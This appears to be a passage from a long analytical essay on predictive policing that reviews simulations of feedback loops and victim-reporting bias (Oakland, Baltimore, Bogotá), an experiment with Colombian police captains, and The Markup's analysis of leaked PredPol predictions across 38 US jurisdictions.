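The urn model can test how far this reply goes. Suppose residents of both districts report crimes every day, whether or not an officer is there, and the department adds these reports to whatever its officer discovers. Reports, like discoveries, are twice as common in A as in B. Ensign and colleagues showed that such reports weaken the runaway loop without entirely removing its effect. Solving their equations for different mixtures gives A's share of patrol in the long run:

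| Weight on victim reports | Weight on discoveries | A's long-run share of patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 10% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

A weight of 90% on reports means that residents of a district report nine crimes for each one that a full-time patrol there would discover. At that weight, the loop adds less than one percentage point to A's share. So the founders have a good answer to the fear of a runaway loop for burglary, which officers rarely discover themselves, but that answer gets weaker as a department adds offences whose discovery depends on police activity.

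Lum had anticipated the reply, writing for HRDAG that arrests and citizen reports share the same problem, since communities differ in how much crime they report just as police differ in how closely they watch. She also argued that switching to crime reports would remove the Oakland result only if police knew about crime equally everywhere and chose to make arrests in poor areas. This is convincing for drug crime, because police discover most of it whether or not they arrest anyone. It is less convincing for burglary, where the record usually starts with the victim's report. Her more general point, that the model inherits bias from its data, does not depend on a feedback loop. Reporting bias, which researchers later simulated for Bogotá, can distort the forecasts even if patrols add no records.

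Police can also distort a victim's report when they record it. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Brantingham works out how crime data would change if officers were biased against some group. When the victim belongs to that group, he expects officers to play the crime down, perhaps by recording a burglary as vandalism or by discouraging the victim from filing a report. The area then looks safer than it is and gets too few patrols. When the suspect belongs to the group, he expects officers to exaggerate the crime, perhaps by recording trespassing as burglary, so the area looks more dangerous than it is and gets too many patrols.

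On this reasoning, the direction of the bias depends on how police learn of a crime. Police mostly deal with suspects in drug possession cases, so over-policing is likely, as in Oakland. They mostly deal with victims in burglary cases, so bias against Black residents should leave Black neighbourhoods with too few patrols. Brantingham thinks downgrading is much more common overall because police depend on the public to report most crimes. He presents this as a hypothesis and has no data on how often officers downgrade or upgrade crimes.

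He also tested how much such bias would change PredPol's estimates. He generated 620 crimes at one location from a formula with known values, removed between 2% and 20% of them at random, and estimated the values again. The estimated background rate fell steadily as he removed more crimes, but on average the estimates mostly stayed within the normal variation between unbiased runs until he had removed about 20%. When he added crimes instead, he saw reason for concern above about 5%.

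These thresholds are less reassuring than they seem. Random variation raises some cells' scores and lowers others, so much of it cancels out over a neighbourhood, but bias moves all the neighbourhood's scores in the same direction. For example, suppose a Black district and a white district each have 100 burglaries, and officers downgrade 10% of those in the Black district. The records show 90 and 100, so a proportional split gives the Black district about 47% of the patrols instead of half. No one could detect this from a single cell's estimates, but residents would still lose the patrols. Brantingham points out that a small bias can decide whether a cell ranks 20th or 21st, which matters if the department patrols only 20 cells.

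### When patrols prevent crime

Both the Oakland simulation and the urn leave out deterrence, which is the main reason for sending patrols. Many mathematical models instead include deterrence as the only effect of police presence. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel, 2021) found this pattern in a review of 20 papers on crime hot spots, at least five of which included police. The models leave out harm by police, which Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel regard as a serious omission given the record of police violence against Black Americans.

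If patrols only deter crime, the feedback works in the other direction. Crime falls in a flagged area, so its score falls too, and the patrols move on. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates this for burglary, with police who respond to slightly outdated records. Officers suppress one hot spot but arrive too late to stop crime from re-emerging elsewhere, so crime keeps rising and falling, and patrols do not settle permanently on one neighbourhood. Average crime was about 1.03 on the model's scale, compared with 1.2 when patrols stayed in fixed places and 0.92 when police had complete, instant data and could deploy perfectly.

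Real patrols both deter and discover crime, and which effect is larger depends on the offence. A marked car may prevent several burglaries without its officers catching a burglar, so recorded burglary falls. In Ratcliffe's Philadelphia experiment, property crime fell where marked cars patrolled. The same officers may find drugs on people nobody would have reported, so recorded drug crime rises. A runaway loop is therefore much more plausible for drug possession than for burglary.

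### Baltimore: the loop on a real city's crime

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) simulated the loop with crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot spot policing, which many departments would use without it. They represented hot spot policing with kernel density estimation, which places a small hill on the map where each past crime occurred and adds the hills together, so the highest ground shows where crimes are densest. One version used only the past month of records. The other also used older records, starting with a full year.

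The simulation ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day a program allocated officers to neighbourhoods and then decided at random which of that day's real recorded crimes they detected. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the neighbourhood, so one officer would detect half of the crimes there and three would detect 87.5%. The program added the detected crimes to the data and made the next day's forecast. The researchers varied three things, which gave them eight scenarios, and ran each scenario 20 times:

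- the number of officers, either 40 or 400
- the crimes, either everything in the city's file or only aggravated assaults
- the sources, either detected crimes alone or detected crimes plus victim reports, with victims reporting 40% of crimes

They measured the racial gap in two ways. The first was the difference between the average share of police in Black neighbourhoods and in white ones. This resembles demographic parity, except that it averages over neighbourhoods regardless of how many people live in each. The second, which resembles proportionality to crime, compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime.

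Hot spot policing also had a feedback problem. The distribution of police between neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month hot spot map, and in three with the longer-term map. PredPol still did better on average over the 300 days. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. The advantage was modest. In additional runs with different reporting rates, its average racial gap was between 5% and 12% smaller than those of the hot spot maps.

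A department that replaced PredPol with hot spot maps would therefore still have a feedback loop. Basing the maps on a long history might slow the loop, since inequality between neighbourhoods grew much more slowly with the longer-term map than with PredPol. Semsar and colleagues warn that, for this reason, PredPol could lose its lead in a longer simulation.

### Which neighbourhoods the loop favours

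In the Baltimore simulation, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when the data included all the crimes in the city's file, but PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults. Semsar and colleagues also listed the neighbourhoods whose share of police most often exceeded their share of crime. With all crimes, PredPol's list was mostly white and included Mount Vernon and Canton, while every neighbourhood on the lists for aggravated assaults was Black except Downtown.

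Part of the explanation is that, in the neighbourhoods with the most crime, white areas had a substantially higher share of all crimes than of aggravated assaults. But the choice of model also mattered. Given the same records of all crimes, the two hot spot maps led to over-policing of mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the only neighbourhood commonly over-policed under all three methods was Sandtown-Winchester, which is Black. Lum had written for HRDAG that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland data. This was not true in Baltimore, though it may be true of records as concentrated as Oakland's.

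Policing could drift towards white neighbourhoods without giving them more police than Black neighbourhoods, which still received more on average in most of the simulations. In some scenarios the drift narrowed the racial gap, because Black neighbourhoods had started with the larger share. If the drift continued long enough, it could open a gap in the other direction.

It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from feedback, because no scenario switches the feedback off to separate its effect from ordinary changes in crime between January and October. The simulation assumes that officers discover half of the burglaries and thefts in a neighbourhood simply by being there. That is much too high, so the simulated loop is probably stronger than a real one would be. Like the Oakland simulation, this one does not let patrols deter crime.

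The Baltimore study also can't show that the city's records are fair to Black residents. It treats recorded crime as all the crime that happened and applies the same reporting rate everywhere, so it counts any enforcement or reporting bias already in the records as a real difference in crime. The city's file covers serious violent and property offences but not drug offences, the category that produced the disparity in Oakland. The two studies can both be right, because they cover different crimes.

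The simulations are evidence against claims that the loop always works in one direction. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses PredPol as an example of harmful mathematics and repeats an argument that biased crime data will lead to over-policing in poor communities of colour. The argument fits drug records like Oakland's, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a loop favours the places where patrols add the most records, and the formula doesn't require those places to be Black neighbourhoods. Segregation makes location a proxy for race, as Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel note, so a loop that concentrates patrols on a few places will usually affect racial groups unequally. Which group gets the extra patrols depends on the offences in the data and where police record them.

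It also matters whom officers meet in those places. The simulation classes downtown Baltimore as a white neighbourhood based on who lives there, but many of the people on its streets live elsewhere. Extra patrols downtown could still lead mainly to stops of Black people, and the simulation would not show this because it only counts officers per neighbourhood. Finding out who is stopped requires records of real stops and arrests, such as those from the Los Angeles trial.

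## Bogotá: when victims in some districts report less crime

The Baltimore simulation used one reporting rate for the whole city. Under-reporting at a uniform rate would do little harm to a forecast, because the areas with the most crime would still produce the most reports. In real cities, reporting rates differ from place to place, so a department can send patrols to the wrong areas even if its forecast uses no data on arrests or police-discovered crime.

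González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, give an example with two areas. In one, victims report 75% of crimes, so 120 reports mean there were 120 / 0.75 = 160 crimes. In the other, victims report 50% of crimes, so 100 reports mean there were 200.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 75% | 50% |
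| Crimes | 160 | 200 |
| Share of all reports | 55% | 45% |
| Share of all crimes | 44% | 56% |

A model that predicts reports ranks A above B, although B has more crime. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to reports, B gets 45% of them, compared with 56% if it divided them in proportion to crime. Collecting more years of data would not help, because the same share of B's crimes would go unreported every year.

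Differences of this size are realistic. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which Colombian victims reported about 31% of crimes overall, 43% in Bogotá and 22% in rural areas. Reporting rates also vary by type of crime. Colombians report around half of vehicle thefts but less than a quarter of extortion cases, and Americans in 2018 reported 63% of robberies but 38% of simple assaults.

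### Simulating the missing reports

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how much differences in victim reporting affect a model like PredPol's. They needed reporting rates for different parts of one city, which are hard to find. The US victim survey covers about 95,000 households, but the government publishes results only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Bogotá's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 randomly chosen residents whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they told the police. For the first half of 2014, it published the answers for each of the city's 19 urban districts.

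The share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%. Multiplying these rates by the population gives a rough number of victims and reports for each district. Four districts show how far the two can diverge:

| District | Residents | Victims | Reporting rate | Estimated victims | Estimated reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
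| Usaquén | 502,000 | 18% | 13% | 90,000 | 11,700 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 374,000 | 12% | 15% | 45,000 | 6,700 |
| Puente Aranda | 258,000 | 14% | 32% | 36,000 | 11,600 |
| Kennedy | 1,088,000 | 13% | 28% | 141,000 | 39,600 |

Usaquén had about two and a half times as many victims as Puente Aranda, but almost the same number of reports. Rafael Uribe Uribe had more victims than Puente Aranda and far fewer reports, so a ranking by reports would put these two districts in the wrong order.

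The survey doesn't show where in a district each crime happened, so the researchers simulated the locations. They generated six years of crimes with a self-exciting process like the one behind PredPol, then removed crimes at random until each district had the right number for its population and victimisation rate. To save computing time, they scaled the populations down to a fortieth of their size. They then marked each crime as reported with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate, which gave them one record of all the simulated crimes and another of only the reported ones.

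They fitted a self-exciting model to each record, using 1,500 days of data and a grid of one-kilometre squares. For each of the next 189 days, they selected the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city, and compared them with the 50 squares where the true risk was highest. They repeated this 50 times with new simulated crimes. The model fitted to the complete record selected about the right number of hot spots in every district, as expected, because it had almost the same form as the process that generated the crimes. Any larger errors from the model fitted to reported crimes must therefore come from the missing reports. The simulation included no police, so a feedback loop can't explain the errors.

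The missing reports moved many of the predicted hot spots. In Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate, the model selected on average 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have. In Kennedy it selected 126.1%, or 3.3 squares too many each day. In Antonio Nariño, where victims reported 33% of crimes, the model given only reported crimes was more than three times as likely as the model given all crimes to select a square on days when the district had no true hot spot.

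Akpinar and colleagues also measured how much true crime a square needed before the model would select it. With the complete record, the threshold was similar in all the districts that regularly had hot spots. With only the reports, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy. This violates proportionality to crime, since two streets with the same amount of crime can get different amounts of patrol only because people on one of them call the police more often.

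The researchers got similar results when they replaced PredPol's formula with a moving average, which forecasts crime in a square from a weighted average of its own past counts. A department that switched from PredPol to a moving average would therefore still have reporting bias in its forecasts.

### Which residents lose patrols

When a department with a fixed number of prediction boxes misplaces one, people in the area that should have had it lose protection, and people in the area that gets it may be stopped and searched more often than local crime justifies. An audit for over-policing alone would detect the error in Kennedy but miss the one in Usaquén. Averaging the errors across the city would hide both, because they would offset each other in the average even though extra patrols in Kennedy don't help a burglary victim in Usaquén.

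Reporting bias can leave disadvantaged areas with too few patrols. Victims may not report a crime because they fear retaliation or expect the police to treat it as trivial. According to research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims involved in illegal activity are less likely to report violence against them, especially in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. People whom the police have stopped or questioned are also less likely to report later crimes, and this effect is stronger for African Americans and poorer people.

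Heavy policing could therefore make an area look safer in a model of victim reports. In Milwaukee, residents reported far less crime, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A forecast based on those reports would have moved patrols away from these neighbourhoods even if crime had stayed the same.

But poor or Black neighbourhoods do not always report less crime. In one American study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Another study found that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were less likely to report simple assaults, but found no such link for robberies or aggravated assaults. Where Black victims report a larger share of crimes than other victims do, a model trained on reports would tend to send more patrols to their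 neighbourhoods than the crime there warrants.

Bogotá's results don't divide simply by wealth either. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, lost most of its hot spots, while middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy were among the districts that gained them. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's low reporting rate may partly reflect its larger share of burglaries and thefts, since people are less likely to report crimes they consider less serious. They had no data on survey respondents' race or ethnicity, so the simulation can't show whether the errors affected any ethnic group more than others.

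District averages can also hide differences within a district. Usaquén contains poor neighbourhoods such as El Codito. In the national survey that González and colleagues cite, people in Bogotá's richest residential categories were twice as likely to report a crime as people in the poorest. If the same gap exists within districts, poor blocks could lose patrols to richer blocks nearby.

### Estimating the crimes nobody reported

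The worked example corrected each area's figures by dividing them by the area's reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues did the same with each square's forecast, using the reporting rate of its district. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the correct number, but the model often selected the wrong squares within a district. In Engativá, the correction moved the threshold for selecting a square further from its correct value.

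The correction has this weakness because it multiplies the count in every square of a district by the same number. Suppose one square in Usaquén has 20 crimes and another has 15. At a reporting rate of 13%, the police would receive an average of only two or three reports from each. By chance, the square with 15 crimes will have at least as many reports as the square with 20 about 47% of the time. Dividing both counts by 0.13 doesn't change their order.

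Correcting the ranking would require a reporting rate for every square, and so a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas. The surveys would also have to ask where each crime happened. Victim surveys usually record where people live, but a resident of Usaquén may have been robbed in the city centre. Even a city's average reporting rate can be uncertain. The national survey gives 43% for Bogotá, while the average across districts in the chamber of commerce's 2014 survey was 22.7%. The surveys covered different years, and only differences between areas affect the ranking, but a department would still have to decide which survey to trust.

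Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, try to avoid the need for a victim survey. They use a neural network with two branches. One branch estimates the true number of crimes in a census tract from past crime records and mobile phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the tract's reporting rate from census data. For property crime it uses the poverty and unemployment rates, and for violent crime it uses seven characteristics, including poverty and the share of residents born abroad. The network multiplies the two estimates to predict the number of recorded crimes:

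$$z_{i,t} = y_{i,t} \times \pi_i$$

- $z_{i,t}$ is the predicted number of recorded crimes in tract $i$ on day $t$.
- $y_{i,t}$ is the estimated number of crimes that really happen there.
- $\pi_i$ is the tract's estimated reporting rate, between 0 and 1. It also covers crimes that victims reported but police did not record.

During training, the program adjusts both branches until $z$ is close to the recorded number of crimes. To make forecasts, the researchers drop the reporting branch and use only $y$. A tract counts as a predicted hot spot if its $y$ is above the city's average for that day.

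Wu and Frias-Martinez tested the method on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. They compared white residents with Black, Hispanic and Asian residents on four measures of fairness, for a total of 48 comparisons per type of crime. They counted the method as an improvement over another network if it shrank the gap between groups by more than 5%. It improved on the same network without the reporting branch in 69% of comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. It improved on a simpler network, which used only past crimes and no phone data, in 58% and 54%.

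The forecasts also became less accurate in most cases. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the hot spots and most of its warnings are correct. For property crime, the score fell from 0.543 to 0.444 in Minneapolis but did not change in Chicago. For violent crime, it fell in all four cities, including from 0.286 to 0.215 in Chicago. These losses are hard to interpret because the researchers had to score the forecasts against recorded crime, so a correct warning counts as a mistake if nobody in the tract called the police.

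A more serious problem is that the recorded data can't show how to divide $z$ into its two parts. A tract with 20 recorded crimes may have had 40 crimes and a reporting rate of 50%, or 25 crimes and a rate of 80%. Both fit the data perfectly. How the network splits $z$ depends largely on which variables the researchers gave to each branch. If recorded crime is high in poor tracts, the reporting branch can fit this by assigning them a high reporting rate, even if the real reason is more crime.

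The results give some reason to suspect this. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite evidence that low-income households under-report crime. Adding the missing crimes should usually raise the forecasts for poor areas, and so for many minority areas. But they found that the correction reduced the share of minority residents living in predicted hot spots. This counts as an improvement under demographic parity, but it could leave victims in those areas with less protection. To check the model's reporting rates, Wu and Frias-Martinez would need a victim survey with results for each tract, though they can run the model without one.

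### Police captains and the missing crimes

Even if a department knew all the reporting rates, its officers might not use them. González and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with 182 captains of Colombia's National Police, who were training in Bogotá for promotion. Captains often command police stations and use crime reports to decide where to send patrols. The January 2026 draft of the study is still marked preliminary and incomplete, but its main results match those in the November 2025 draft.

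In each round, a captain saw two fictional neighbourhoods and decided which had more crime. In most rounds, the screen showed the number of reports and the reporting rate for each. Captains had a minute and an on-screen calculator, and earned $5 if they were right in a randomly chosen round. The researchers set the number of reports equal to crimes multiplied by the reporting rate, so dividing reports by the rate always gave the right answer. Before starting, the captains answered questions to check that they understood this, and the researchers corrected any mistakes.

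The captains chose correctly in 77% of the pairs where the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime. When the neighbourhood with more reports had less crime, as in the worked example, they were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Weak arithmetic does not explain most of the difference, because captains who answered every maths question correctly still did much worse on these harder pairs.

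Many captains did not seem to think the reporting rate mattered. In one round they could choose one piece of information to see with the number of reports, and 36% chose something other than the reporting rate, such as unemployment or average age. Removing the other information from the screen in later rounds did not improve their answers. Among the third of captains who most doubted that crime reports in real police data reflect true crime, accuracy hardly fell on the harder pairs, but it fell by almost 49 percentage points among the third who trusted the reports most.

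The researchers also gave some captains two fictional cities with equal crime on average but reporting rates 30 percentage points apart. These captains were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the city where people reported more. The cities had no racial or social identity, so prejudice against their residents can't explain the choice. A department that gives up software and returns to commanders' judgement may therefore keep much of the reporting bias.

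In the last six rounds, some captains, chosen at random, received recommendations from an algorithm. They knew whether it adjusted for reporting rates or used only the raw reports. On the pairs where the adjustment mattered, the adjusting algorithm was right 78% of the time and the other 13%, according to the 2025 draft. Most captains would have been far more accurate if they had simply followed the adjusting algorithm.

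On average, however, the correcting algorithm did not significantly improve accuracy on these pairs. Captains who had mostly ignored reporting rates in earlier rounds rejected its recommendations in more than two thirds of the cases where the adjustment mattered. They rejected the raw-report algorithm's recommendations only about a fifth of the time, because these usually matched their own judgments. Captains who already adjusted for reporting rates had less need of the correcting algorithm, though they tended to follow it.

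The task was much simpler than planning patrols, and easier in one respect, because real commanders never know a neighbourhood's exact reporting rate. But they may know about crimes missing from the data, for instance from talking to shopkeepers who have stopped calling the police. If a department required commanders to follow a corrected map, it would lose this knowledge, which might be most useful where victims report least.

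## PredPol's leaked predictions for 38 US jurisdictions

In December 2021, The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology, and the technology site Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to 38 American police and sheriff's departments. The studies of Oakland, Baltimore and Bogotá instead ran forecasting models on simulated or historical crime. PredPol's prediction boxes fell more often where Black, Latino and poor residents lived. Whether this was unfair depends partly on how much crime people in those places suffered, which the journalists did not measure.

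### How the journalists found and ranked the predictions

The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) describes how Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at Gizmodo, found the files. He had built a search engine for police records, and the first term he entered was "PredPol". The results led him to a cloud storage folder that the company had left without a password. It held 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. Some clients were not police forces, including one that was using the software to predict oil theft in Venezuela.

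The journalists kept only US city and county departments with at least six months of predictions. They also removed predictions for dates when a department wasn't using the software. The remaining 38 jurisdictions ranged from Jacksonville, Texas, to Los Angeles, and the predictions ran from February 2018 to January 2021.

Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift and a box of about 500 by 500 feet. No current census data on race and income existed for areas that small, so the journalists used census block groups, which averaged 28 city blocks and 1,600 residents. They ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions. They called the top 5% the most targeted and the bottom 5% the least targeted, then compared the residents of each set with those of the whole jurisdiction. Census estimates for such small areas have wide margins of error, so they reported the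 lowest figures within those margins.

### Who lived in the targeted areas

White residents were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in only 8 of the 38 jurisdictions, and in the least-targeted areas in 28. For Black and Latino residents, the pattern was reversed:

| Number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| the group's share of the most-targeted areas was above its share of the jurisdiction | 25 | 21 | 8 |
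| the group's share of the least-targeted areas was above its share of the jurisdiction | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| most of the group lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median, or none | 4 | 7 | 20 |

The Markup also reports that in 32 jurisdictions the most-targeted areas had a higher share of "Black or Latino" residents. That number is less striking if it includes every place where either group was over-represented, because each jurisdiction then had two ways to qualify. The figures for white residents don't have this problem because they cover only one group.

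The disparity was moderate on average. The Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole, the Latino share was 16% higher and the white share was 17% lower. These are relative differences, so in a city that was 20% Black, the most-targeted areas would be about 26% Black. Some places had much larger gaps. In Salisbury, Maryland, the Black share was at least 26% in the median block group and at least 51% in the most-targeted ones.

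The predictions tracked income at least as closely as race. Low-income households (under $45,000 a year) were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, while households earning over $200,000 were over-represented in only 8. The journalists also calculated how closely the ranking of areas by predictions matched their ranking by each group's population, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median correlation was 0.27 for low-income households, 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. The journalists didn't compare equally poor neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups, so the analysis can't separate the effect of race from that of poverty.

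Block groups are much larger than prediction boxes, so a box in a mostly white block group might fall on a street where few white people live. The journalists checked this with block-level data from the 2010 census, using 135 block groups that had received predictions and whose racial make-up had changed little since 2010. In 89 of them (66%), the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. The same was true in 36 of the 46 majority-white block groups (78%). In one of these, in the Los Angeles neighbourhood of Northridge, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. The main analysis may therefore understate the disparity, but the check covered only 2% of block groups.

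Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern, and some of these exceptions show the limits of counting residents. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on the car parks of shopping centres in affluent white areas. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many were for drink-driving and other traffic offences on main roads. The analysis counted nearby residents as the people affected, although officers would mostly have met shoppers and drivers. The same problem affected downtown Baltimore in the simulation.

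### Public housing and arrests

The journalists then mapped about 4,000 public and subsidised housing sites, including homeless shelters and homes for elderly people. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three quarters of the sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median. In 10, the software predicted crime nearly every day on blocks with public housing.

PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex with 111 units in Elgin, Illinois, compared with 154 for a majority-white area about four miles away. Elgin's deputy police chief said that arrests at the complex and emergency calls had both gone into the algorithm, but that officers spent a lot of time there because of separate police programmes, not the predictions. Contact with police can lead to eviction in Elgin, because a city ordinance requires leases to allow it if a tenant, relative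 or guest is involved in crime. One mother of three received an eviction notice after police arrested her boyfriend for trespassing and weapons possession while he waited in the car park to give her money for the children.

That arrest happened during a PredPol prediction, but the department denied that the prediction had led to it. The journalists had the same difficulty linking arrests to predictions everywhere. They collected more than 270,000 arrest records from 11 departments and found that the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than their jurisdictions as a whole. But arrest rates in those areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. The most likely explanation is that the software mostly pointed to places where police already made many arrests, and that individual predictions changed little.

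Some officers may have ignored the boxes, but most departments would not release records of when officers visited them. In Los Angeles, the police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. The 2021 analysis therefore measures where PredPol recommended patrols, not how much extra policing residents experienced. In *Surya Mattu and Aaron Sankin on the perils of crime prediction algorithms*, Aaron Sankin, one of the journalists, said that for this reason they could not tell how large any feedback loop was.

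### How segregation connects race to place

PredPol's formula used only the type, time and place of past crimes. The company said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive policing models. Leaving out race doesn't guarantee this, mainly because residential segregation links place to race.

For example, in a city of 100,000 people, 30% of them Black, the prediction boxes might cover areas with 10,000 residents. If every area had the same racial mix, 3,000 of those residents would be Black wherever the software put the boxes. If Black and white residents lived in entirely separate areas, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 10,000, depending on where the boxes were. Choosing where to put them would then also determine which racial group they covered, even if nobody intended it.

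Segregation can also affect how much crime each place has. Brunson, Vélez and Tapia (2024), in *A race-centered critique of place-based research and policing*, argue that research on hot spots usually attributes crime to opportunities on a particular street, such as a bar or an abandoned house, and neglects how they came to be there. Discrimination in housing and lending concentrated poverty in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Residents with little political influence found it hard to get the city to deal with unsafe buildings or negligent landlords. One study they cite found more violence and burglary in areas that a federal agency had graded as poor mortgage risks 70 years earlier. Those grades reflected racial and class bias.

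If this account is right, more accurate records would not remove all of the racial disparity from a crime map. Some of the disparity would come from biased records, but some would come from real differences in crime that discrimination had helped to create. A model that predicted these differences perfectly would still send more patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

Brunson and colleagues accept two important points in the case for predicting places: most crime records begin with a victim or witness, and Black victims report violent crime at higher rates. But they note that call handlers then decide how serious a call is and sometimes whether to send anyone, which can introduce racial bias before an officer arrives. They recommend that police also use medical records, surveys and residents' accounts to find dangerous places.

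Brunson and colleagues are also concerned about what happens inside hot spots. In *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, Neil and MacDonald (2022) found that arrests in six American cities were strongly concentrated in a few block groups. In later work that Brunson and colleagues quote, Neil and MacDonald found that hot spots of crime were also hot spots of arrests and contributed heavily to citywide racial disparities. Evaluations rarely examine how officers treat people in hot spots. Brunson and colleagues cite a review in which only seven of 65 studies of hot spot policing looked at relations between police and residents.

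They want policing that is both effective and fair, without asking for fewer police. They also want research into why a place has so much crime, as well as where crime happens.

### Unequal targeting or unequal crime

The company said areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. Its founders had tested a version of the algorithm that distributed patrols more evenly between racial groups in Indianapolis, but the company did not adopt it. Its chief executive said the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

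The journalist Jesse Singal made a similar objection at greater length in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)* (2022). He argued that an accurate algorithm would also have predicted more crime in poorer and Blacker neighbourhoods, because people there suffer more of it. His objection is correct. The most important limit on the 2021 findings is that the analysis compared predictions with population but not with victimisation, so its results fit both a biased model and an accurate one.

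Comparing police stops with population alone settles little about bias, because the choice of comparison can change the result a great deal. MacDonald, in *Race Crime and Police Interaction*, cites a study of police stops in New York in which the Black stop rate was 4.23 times the white rate by population, but only 1.43 times after the researcher controlled for crime and arrest rates in each precinct. The second figure may understate bias, because biased policing can itself raise the arrest rate.

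The Markup and Gizmodo's main reply to the company was that reported crime differs from actual crime. Federal surveys have found that white and higher-income victims are less likely than Black, Latino and poorer victims to report violent crime, so a model based on crime reports would underestimate violent crime in white neighbourhoods.

Singal replied that the difference in reporting is much smaller than the difference in victimisation. Between 2006 and 2010, Black victims reported about 54% of violent crimes and white victims 46%. In 2008, Black Americans were about 2.2 times as likely as white Americans to be victims of a completed violent crime. If these figures applied throughout a city, unequal reporting would raise the recorded ratio from 2.2 to about 2.6, so most of the disparity on the map would exist even without it. For murder, which rarely goes unrecorded, the Black rate was 5.6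 times the white rate between 2000 and 2019.

But national figures can't show whether the boxes in any of the 38 jurisdictions matched local crime. They also cover violence, while many of the boxes were for burglary or car theft.

The company's defence also depends on departments using victim-reported crime, and some did not. The journalists found that four had used PredPol to predict drug crimes, although the company advised against it because officers have so much discretion over drug enforcement. In Piscataway, the software made nearly 9,600 drug predictions. The police chief did not recall being told which crimes to leave out, and the company said departments made their own choices. Singal's figures on victims are little use for assessing these drug predictions.

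The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their articles suggest. In the interview with Hickey, Sankin said the causes of the pattern included differences in victimisation, unequal reporting and feedback loops. His colleague Surya Mattu said they aimed to show that an algorithm can produce racially unequal results without racial data. The analysis does show this, but it doesn't establish the headline's stronger claim that the software "perpetuates" bias, which would require evidence that the patrols it recommended were out of proportion to crime.

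Singal also objected to the word "targeted" and to the choice to quote local activists who opposed more patrols. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. In a 2021 survey of Cook County, which includes Chicago, 46% of Black residents said their neighbourhood had too few police, compared with 26% of white residents. These polls are much better evidence of general opinion than a few quotations. But people may want more officers to protect them and still object to how officers behave, and no poll covered the software, which many residents did not know existed. Advocates in at least six of the cities were unaware that their police used PredPol. Sankin thought that communities should decide how much policing they wanted, and that publishing the predictions would give them better information for that decision.

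### Testing the predictions in Plainfield

In 2021 the journalists did not test whether the predictions were accurate. Their published methodology explained why, although Singal wrote that they had given no reason. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the officer deterred the crime. To tell which, the journalists needed to know which boxes officers had visited, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, had released enough data. Officers there had visited so few boxes that the journalists first assumed the records were incomplete.

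Plainfield officials later said that the department had paid for the software but never used it to direct patrols, and that the recorded visits were coincidences. This made the city a good place to test the predictions, because patrols had hardly affected the outcome. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 with crimes that people or officers later reported. The journalists left out the 129 boxes that officers had visited. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the right type happened in the box during the shift, which lasted almost 12 hours. They enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

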